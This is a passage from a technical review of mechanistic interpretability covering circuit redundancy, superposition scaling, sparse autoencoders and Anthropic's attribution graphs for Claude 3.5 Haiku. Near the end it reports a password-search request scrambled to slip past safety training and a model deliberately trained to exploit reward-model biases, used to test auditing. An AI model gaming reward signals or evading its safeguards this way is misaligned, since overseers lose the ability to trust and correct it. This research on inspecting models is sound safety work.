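Redundancy also means that the circuit a search finds may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its subnetworks by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

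They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The network's behaviour and the standard tests were therefore not enough to determine how it computed XOR.

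Méloux and colleagues found that widening the hidden layers of XOR networks from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, with no further significant change beyond four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the growth in XOR networks is a poor basis for estimating how many circuits a large transformer contains.

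Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits when treated as a separate network. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why.

Under their test, a circuit only has to work alone. Also requiring the network to fail without the circuit would rule out some of the 85, because two circuits that share no parts cannot both be necessary if each works alone. Some overlapping circuits could still pass, because they can share a part that the network needs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found overlapping circuits that worked about equally well when they repeated their search in Pythia-1.4B.

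Whether this matters depends on how the circuit will be used. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it predicts or helps control behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well. That may be enough for someone who wants to change how a model does a task, but not for an inspector who needs to know which computation the model performs.

### Selecting components before fine-tuning

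Chen and colleagues studied the practice of locating the components responsible for a task, then fine-tuning (further training) only those components and freezing the rest. In Mistral-7B, they selected between 500 and 4,000 components, each an individual weight matrix, such as the one that computes a head's queries. They fine-tuned these on arithmetic while trying to preserve the model's performance on science questions. One of their results could easily be mistaken for evidence that circuits in larger models take up most of the network.

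Chen and colleagues report that the best results came when training could change 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total. This doesn't measure how many components the model needs to do arithmetic, because the frozen ones still ran and contributed to every answer. A component may also help the model learn a better method while contributing little to its current one. Chen and colleagues offer this explanation, and they found that circuits shifted during fine-tuning, especially in the attention heads.

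The differences in accuracy were also small. Across the sizes tested, accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 71% to 76% with components chosen by circuit discovery and from 72% to 75% with the same number chosen at random. These results cast doubt on using a circuit found before training to decide which components to train. To measure the smallest circuit for arithmetic, Chen and colleagues would have had to ablate the other components and check how much of the model's performance remained.

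### The argument from complex systems

Some critics think the difficulty goes beyond any particular search method. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on the flawed assumption that complex systems can readily be explained in terms of their parts. They note that a month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

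Self-repair is a concrete example of their argument. In the example with A and B, A is worth 3 or 1 and B 0 or 2, depending on what else is present, so no list that gives each part a fixed value can describe such a model.

A related argument is based on computational irreducibility, the idea that the quickest way to predict what some systems will do is to run them. If an AI system acting in a complicated environment is irreducible in this sense, even a detailed account of its internal parts may not predict its behaviour in new situations. A coarser model of the whole system might predict it better.

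One reply is that circuit research does not require explaining every neuron. Researchers mostly study features, heads and the causal paths between them, much as systems neuroscientists study the brain. They can move to a coarser level when a finer one fails. Irreducibility also concerns long interactions with an environment, whereas a circuit describes how a model does one narrow task, often choosing a single token.

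The experiments offer some support for this reply. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating an attention layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the parts were less entangled than one might expect from the argument. Prakash and colleagues' account of belief tracking also correctly predicted a wrong answer that a patched Llama model gave.

Individual neurons fit the critics' description better than heads or layers do. Rushing and Nanda suspect that ablating one head slightly changes the direct effects of about 40% of the neurons in the last layer, and that many of these changes cancel out. The argument from complex systems is therefore stronger against explanations built from neurons.

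## How superposition changes with model size

Superposition is one reason single neurons are poor units for explaining a model. A larger model has more dimensions, which should reduce the overlap between features, but it probably also represents more features. Researchers have measured how much some features overlap in models of different sizes, but they know much less about how many features a model has or how many are active at once.

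### Why sparse features share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n features into m dimensions, where m is less than n, and then to restore the list. The features are artificial. Each one is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

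where x is the list of features and x′ is the restored list. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is a sum of directions scaled by the features' values. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and adds a constant, b. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

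Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features and drops the rest. The reason is that its loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The right term grows when two directions overlap, because activating one feature then changes the reading of the other. In a network with no ReLU, fitting in an extra feature by overlapping directions increases the right term at least as much as it reduces the left.

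With the ReLU and a single active feature of value 1, the right term becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps add nothing to this term, because the ReLU sets them to zero. A slightly negative b also removes small positive overlaps, but it makes the readings of active features a little low.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. The network can give the features the directions 1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If both features have a value of 0.8, they cancel and the network loses both. This can happen on 1% of inputs when each feature is active on 10% of them, but on only 0.01% when each is active on 1%. Sparsity therefore favours overlap, because the harm from sharing a dimension falls with the square of how often the features are active, while the benefit of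 representing an extra feature falls only in proportion.

The number of features that fit also depends on the readout method. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the same case of two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of their variance, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

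When features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions in the toy model doubles the number of features it learns, so the number of features per dimension stays the same. This changes once the network has no more features to add. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where a network in superposition still leaves some features out, from full representation, where it includes them all. Under full representation, extra width can only spread the same features out. It is unknown which case applies to large language models.

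### Overlap and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied why larger models predict text better, using a version of the toy model in which some features occur much more often than others, as words do. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that here either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes their lengths towards 1.

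Under weak superposition, the network represents the most common features almost without overlap and ignores the others. Its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur, so the benefit of extra width depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its loss comes from the overlaps between them. In networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, this loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues tried three very different distributions of feature frequency and measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where 1 means inverse proportion. In further tests, the loss fell faster than this when a few features were much more common than the rest.

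The 1/m has a geometric explanation. In a space with m dimensions, take a vector of length 1 and any m mutually perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the vector's overlaps with those directions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Directions spread evenly through the space have the same average. Arranging them more carefully does not help much, since among ν vectors of length 1 the largest overlap is always at least

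√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. Squaring that gives 1/m again.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The mean squared overlap between these directions roughly followed 1/m, but the data were noisy and they did not fit a curve to them. They did fit one to the models' prediction loss on four collections of text:

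L = C/mᵃ + L₀

C and a are the same for all models, and L₀ is a separate constant for each family and collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, similar to the 0.88 ± 0.06 inferred from published results on the Chinchilla models.

We can learn little from these results about the features in a circuit. Liu and colleagues used tokens because a model's vocabulary is a known list, whereas nobody has a list of its other features. In GPT-2 small, the signal that marks which name occurred twice is not a token, and later heads use it before the output matrix is applied. A vocabulary also need not grow with the model. With 50,000 tokens, a model of width 768 has about 65 tokens per dimension and a model of width 8,192 has about six. If the wider model used its extra dimensions to represent a million new features in its middle layers, the overlap between its tokens would not reveal them. Random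 directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so finding this value in a trained model is weak evidence about how training arranged the tokens.

The fitted loss exponent is also ambiguous because wider models in these families are usually deeper too, with the number of parameters growing roughly as the 2.5th power of the width. This makes it hard to separate the effect of width on loss from the effect of overall size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers, and argue that this part probably shrinks at a similar rate. They also observe that developers going from 70 to 700 billion parameters have mostly added depth. If so, token overlap would fall more slowly with each added parameter in the largest models.

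### How many features are active at once

Every other feature active on the same input interferes with the reading of a given feature. Random directions give a rough estimate of this interference. In a model of width m, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√m, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small (width 768) and 0.011 for Chinchilla (width 8,192).

Suppose k features are active with a strength of 1, and someone reads a feature that is absent. The reading should be 0, but each active feature adds or subtracts a small amount. Because the signs are random, these amounts partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(k/m). The last column of the table gives the number of absent features, out of a million, that would be mistaken for present ones if any reading above 0.5 counted as present. This number assumes that the interference is normally distributed.

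| Width | Active features | Typical overlap of two features | Typical total interference | False readings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.36 | 83,000 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.35 | 76,000 |

The wider model is much easier to read with 100 active features, but with 1,000 it is about as hard to read as the narrow one, even though any two of its features overlap less than a third as much. Total interference stays constant if the number of active features grows in proportion to width, here by a factor of 10.7. This is consistent with the results from Liu and colleagues' toy networks, whose loss rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features.

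The calculation describes the average case. If all the overlaps had the same sign, 100 active features at width 8,192 would produce interference of about 1.1, more than the reading of a feature that is present. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Someone inspecting a model for rare behaviour has reason to consider the unlucky combinations as well as the average.

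It is therefore crucial to know how the number of active features changes with model size, but this is hard to measure. A larger model might recognise more properties of each word, which would raise the number. It might also replace several general features with one specific feature, which would lower it. Counting the active features in a sparse autoencoder is not conclusive, because the researcher usually chooses that number, directly or through a training penalty.

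### Stored facts and single neurons

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured superposition in the middle of the model to find out why models deteriorate when someone edits many of their stored facts one after another. They took the activations inside MLPs for the subjects of 128 facts and whitened them, rescaling them to vary equally and independently in every direction. They then calculated the overlap between each pair of facts. An overlap of 0 means editing one fact leaves the other unchanged, and an overlap of 1 means both change together.

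All the models had some overlap in every layer, and within each of three families (GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2) the overlap tended to be weaker in larger models. But Hu and colleagues inferred this trend from kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis describes only the distribution's shape, so halving every overlap would not change it. The first-layer overlaps in four models (three sizes of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J) are better evidence, because they cluster more tightly around zero in the larger models.

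Some pairs of facts overlapped almost completely at every size. In the first layer, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap above 0.95 in all four of these models and 1.00 in GPT-J. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would change Bukovsky's too. The trend also did not hold across model families, since the Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. The 128 facts, like the vocabulary, are a fixed list, so this measure cannot detect features that only the larger models have.

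Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons it takes to detect a feature. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to a small number of neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

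On average, larger models concentrated each feature in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by type of feature. It was clear for programming languages and facts about people. Representations of parts of speech and compound words changed little, and the smallest models had the most concentrated representations of some very simple properties of the text. Gurnee and colleagues think two processes compete. Larger models have enough neurons to dedicate one to a rarer feature, but they can also split a general feature into several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting.

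They also found a feature spread over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. No single neuron they examined responded only to the phrase "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from other text. A circuit made of whole neurons would have to include all three, along with their responses to everything else.

Other neurons seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text. Removing a French neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one about 12,000, so other neurons in the larger model may well carry much of the same information. So a neuron in a large model can be easy to interpret and still be a minor part of the circuit.

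Probes can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. Most of the rest was section headings.

The two studies disagree about where superposition is strongest. Gurnee and colleagues estimated from the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest, while Hu and colleagues found less overlap in early layers than in late ones. The studies may have measured different things. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions are perpendicular, if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Hu and colleagues found that facts were close to perpendicular only after whitening, and saw no such tendency in the unprocessed activations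 of two Llama models.

### Two models with the same number of parameters

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that two common assumptions about features cannot both be true. The first is that superposition, with features as sparse directions within a layer, fully explains how models represent them. The second is that features are universal, so models trained on the same data that perform equally well will have the same features.

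The argument relies on an earlier finding that a transformer's performance depends on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. Two models, A and B, can therefore have the same number of parameters and the same loss even if B's layers are twice as wide. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the number of layers, B has only a quarter as many layers. With layers twice as wide, B has half as many neurons in total. If both models have the same features, B must fit twice as many into each neuron.

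But sparsity limits how many features can fit. If each feature is active on a share p of inputs, compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse data from few measurements) allows at most about 1/(p log(1/p)) features per neuron, up to a constant factor. This is about 22 for p = 1% and 145 for p = 0.1%. Fitting more features per neuron requires sparser features, but how often a feature occurs depends on the text, not the model's shape. Katta concludes that either the models have different features or superposition is not the full explanation.

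The conclusion holds only if model A uses more than half the capacity that sparsity allows. Otherwise, B can double its features per neuron without exceeding the limit. The argument also divides the features evenly among the layers, as if each feature belonged to a single layer, but the residual stream can carry a feature through many layers.

If the universality assumption fails, a circuit made of features in one model may have no exact counterpart in another model that performs equally well. Even if both models use the same algorithm, a researcher might have to identify its features from scratch in each.

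### Computing with overlapping features

The overlap measurements and Katta's argument are about how a model stores features. A circuit also has to compute new features from old ones. To recognise "social security", for example, a model must detect that the current token is "security" and that the previous one was "social".

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied this operation, a logical AND, for every pair of m features. The obvious method uses a separate neuron for each pair. Each neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

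Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, which makes the neuron active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. One neuron cannot identify which pair is present, but any given pair is in the subsets of several neurons. The average output of those neurons is close to 1 if both features are present and close to 0 otherwise, because so few other features are active at the same time. For m features, the number of neurons grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. Having 1,000 times as many features creates about a million times as many pairs but requires only about 100 times as many neurons.

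Hänni and colleagues extended the method to deep networks by adding layers that correct the accumulated errors. A network of width d can then simulate a network of simple logic gates about d^1.5 wide. They also proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights is very likely to support this kind of readout.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on such compression. A network needs enough parameters to specify which of the many possible tasks it performs. If it computes m′ features, each by combining a pair of inputs, specifying the pairs takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of features that n neurons can merely store grows exponentially with n. They also describe a network that comes close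 to the limit on computation.

When width increases from 768 to 8,192, the number of neurons grows about 11-fold and this limit grows about 84-fold, so the limit per neuron grows about eightfold. If real models use this capacity, each neuron in a larger model may take part in more computations, even as the overlap between any two stored features falls. Wider layers could then make features easier to read but the circuits that compute them harder to separate.

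The limit is also relevant to Katta's argument. The limit depends on the number of weights rather than neurons, so models A and B could compute about the same number of features. The conflict would then be only about how the models store those features.

Shared computation makes circuits harder to isolate than shared storage does. If many neurons compute each AND, and each neuron contributes to many ANDs, ablating one neuron slightly weakens many computations without stopping any. Ablating all the neurons that compute one AND stops it but damages the others. An experimenter could then show that a task fails without its circuit and still not have isolated the circuit, because other tasks would fail too.

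Using features instead of neurons as nodes does not remove the problem, because the connections between features still pass through shared neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) examine connections between features that result from superposition and have no use in the model. They consider these connections a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its output on one prompt with an attribution graph. On one prompt, most features are inactive, so most spurious connections carry nothing. A general explanation would have to separate real connections from spurious ones for all features at once.

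So far, the evidence that networks compute in superposition comes from proofs that suitable weights exist and from small trained networks, with little from large language models. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute absolute values while their features are in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that earlier toy models of this kind have a hidden layer smaller than the input, which makes it hard to tell whether they compute in superposition or compress the computation in some other way.

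### Larger dictionaries and the remaining error

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to identify about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Adler and Shavit quote the team's view that this was quite likely still "orders of magnitude short" of the full set.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured how the error of such dictionaries depends on their size. For activations from GPT-4, the following formula fitted the mean squared error of a dictionary with n entries, of which k are active at a time:

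L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The left term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right term does not depend on n, so no dictionary removes it, however large. The table shows the errors that the formula gives for two values of k, including extrapolations to very large dictionaries:

| Entries active at a time | 1 million entries | 1 billion entries | Unlimited entries |
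|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active entries, making the dictionary a thousand times larger removes only about 30% of the error. Some error remains at any dictionary size, and halving the rest takes a dictionary about 70 times as large. Allowing more active entries reduces the error but makes each activation harder to interpret, and the formula applies only while the number of active entries, k, is small compared with the model's width.

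This slow improvement does not seem unique to GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to vectors that summarise whole texts, instead of activations from inside a language model. The error fell as a power of the dictionary's size, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.18, so halving the error would take a dictionary about 50 to 320 times as large.

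*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also compared models of different sizes. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that features become harder to extract as models grow, but it does not establish why. Larger models may have more features in total and so need more dictionary entries. Or they may have more features active at once, in which case 32 entries would describe their activations less well however good the dictionary was.

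The size of a dictionary is also a poor estimate of how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can split one of the model's features into several entries and still score well. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A larger dictionary with lower error may therefore not capture more of the features the model uses.

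The error matters for circuits because it contains information that the model uses but the dictionary lacks. Transcoders leave a similar error. An experimenter can add the error back to preserve the model's behaviour, but the circuit then includes a vector that nobody has explained.

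## Feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published feature circuits, with the unexplained errors left in, from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

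Lindsey and colleagues call Haiku both a frontier model and Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size and, at the time, also offered a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Frontier" here means a commercial model from a leading laboratory, not necessarily one close in size to the most capable models of its time.

### Replacing the MLPs

The method uses a variant of the transcoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

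a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where E_ℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The imitation of the MLP's output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared error over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

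The cross-layer transcoder shortens circuits because its features write to many layers. A model often amplifies the same information in one layer after another, and ordinary transcoders represent each repetition with a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

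The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and its error is about 11.5%. Haiku's error is almost twice as high even though its dictionary is three times as large and uses more features per token. This fits the earlier evidence that features are harder to extract from larger models, but Ameisen and colleagues trained the two dictionaries on different mixes of text and with different penalties.

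The simplest test of a dictionary is to run the model with every MLP replaced. In the 18-layer model (not Haiku), the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

### Building a graph for one prompt

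Because errors in one layer affect the next, Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a more exact model, the local replacement model, which they build for each prompt, instead of this replacement model. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP. In the local replacement model, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation, so that the model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

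The match is exact by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder works like the model. Even if the transcoder contributed nothing, the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP and the match would still be exact.

Fixing attention and normalisation makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. For an active feature s and a later feature t, it is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

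where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads that do not pass through another feature. The input to t is the sum of all the influences on it, and t is active if this sum exceeds its threshold. Dunefsky and colleagues had used essentially the same calculation with ordinary transcoders.

The result is an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* lists four kinds of node: prompt tokens, the active features at each position, error terms, and up to ten candidates for the next token. Nothing in the graph influences an error term, so a path traced backward from the answer stops when it reaches one.

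Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a Texas feature directly supplies 10% of the input to the answer "Austin". It also supplies 40% of the input to another feature, which supplies 50% of the input to "Austin". The Texas feature's total influence is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. By default, the procedure keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then removes the weakest edges between them.

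Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table shows how the graph for one acronym-completion prompt shrinks as pruning becomes stricter. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, not counting error terms.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
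|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with the same role into "supernodes". They do this by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough. Grouping is necessary because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A larger dictionary captures more of the model, but the features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which leaves more grouping to do.

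### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both a route from Dallas to "Austin" through Texas and a direct one. In the first, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capitals groups both raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that one word. The direct route is an edge from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also noticed a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely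 next word, much as the negative name movers do with names in GPT-2 small.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku. After labelling and grouping the features, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas group suppressed the Texas features but hardly affected the capitals group. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a 98% probability for "Austin" before any intervention. With the Dallas group inhibited, Haiku's leading answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named a state capital but no longer identified the right state. When the researchers inhibited the capitals group instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

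They also replaced the features for one state with those for another. They identified a group of California features using a version of the prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required much stronger activation, perhaps because the features for such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

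The swap is good evidence for the two-step route because it produced a specific, predicted answer that does not appear in the prompt. If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would not have produced California's capital. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from saying that it is present in a model to explaining what the model computes with it, and the stronger claims require an intervention of this kind.

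Changes inside the model are weaker evidence than changes in its answers, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the direct effects that the graph predicts. Only effects in later layers test the graph. The researchers also generally tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which they suspect is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

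The experiment did not isolate a circuit, because the researchers did not test whether these groups of features can produce the answer on their own. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams omit parts the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting. In an arithmetic problem, for example, many features represent only that the text is about numbers. The Dallas graph also describes a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on thousands.

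### Errors and false shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of each graph comes from unexplained error. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt's tokens through features, and 39% came from error terms. With ordinary transcoders, 37% came from the tokens. They don't report these percentages for Haiku, whose dictionary has a larger reconstruction error than the 18-layer model's.

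The errors can hide the mechanism a researcher is looking for. In one test, Haiku refused a request to write a program that searches for passwords, which had been partly scrambled to get past its safety training. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the refusal began. Unusual prompts like this one are poorly represented in a transcoder's training text, and they are the ones a safety inspector would most want to understand.

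Even a dictionary with no error could misrepresent the mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they imitated the MLPs more accurately.

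The cross-layer design makes the recovered circuit more likely to omit intermediate steps. Suppose a model computes "A and B" in its first layer and combines the result with C in its second. A cross-layer feature in the first layer can read A, B and C together and write the final result directly to the second layer's output. The output is correct, but the circuit doesn't show that the model computed "A and B" first. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, found this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The usual penalty on active features can favour these shallower circuits because they can need fewer active features. The project also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

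This bias should produce more missed steps than spurious ones. In the Dallas graph, the route through Texas is therefore more trustworthy than the direct edge from Dallas to "Austin", which could reflect a step the transcoder skipped. The swap also supports the Texas route independently of the graph.

### The prompts that gave no insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal, has no stated criterion, and would depend on the prompts chosen. The published cases are successes, and even in those the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

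In successful cases, a trained person could spot the main mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture in one to two hours, although the interventions could take longer. This is faster than starting a new research project, but still slow for checking thousands of answers.

One case study applied the method to behavior an inspector might look for, using a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient to put in a soup. Features representing reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer in the graph, less than features for ordinary cooking, but inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The bias features were active in every conversation between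 a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant.

The researchers knew in advance what this model had learned to do. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if nobody knew a model's goals, the method would very likely miss the computation that matters. They say a search that finds nothing wrong should only slightly change one's view of a model's safety.

### Why attention looks where it does

Because the graph is built with the attention patterns fixed, it does not show what causes them. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. An induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", as researchers already knew from much smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could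 see this result as a step backward.

Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to a feature that is active on the text after the label "(B)". Ameisen and colleagues then found, through further manual work, three features that are active on correct answers, and showed by intervention that they were crucial. Like Lieberum and colleagues in their study of Chinchilla, they could not explain how the model recognises the right answer.

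One solution is to split attention scores between features. A head's score for two positions depends on the residual stream x at one and y at the other, through a fixed matrix M. If each stream is a sum of feature directions, x = Σ aᵢuᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, then

xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ M vⱼ)

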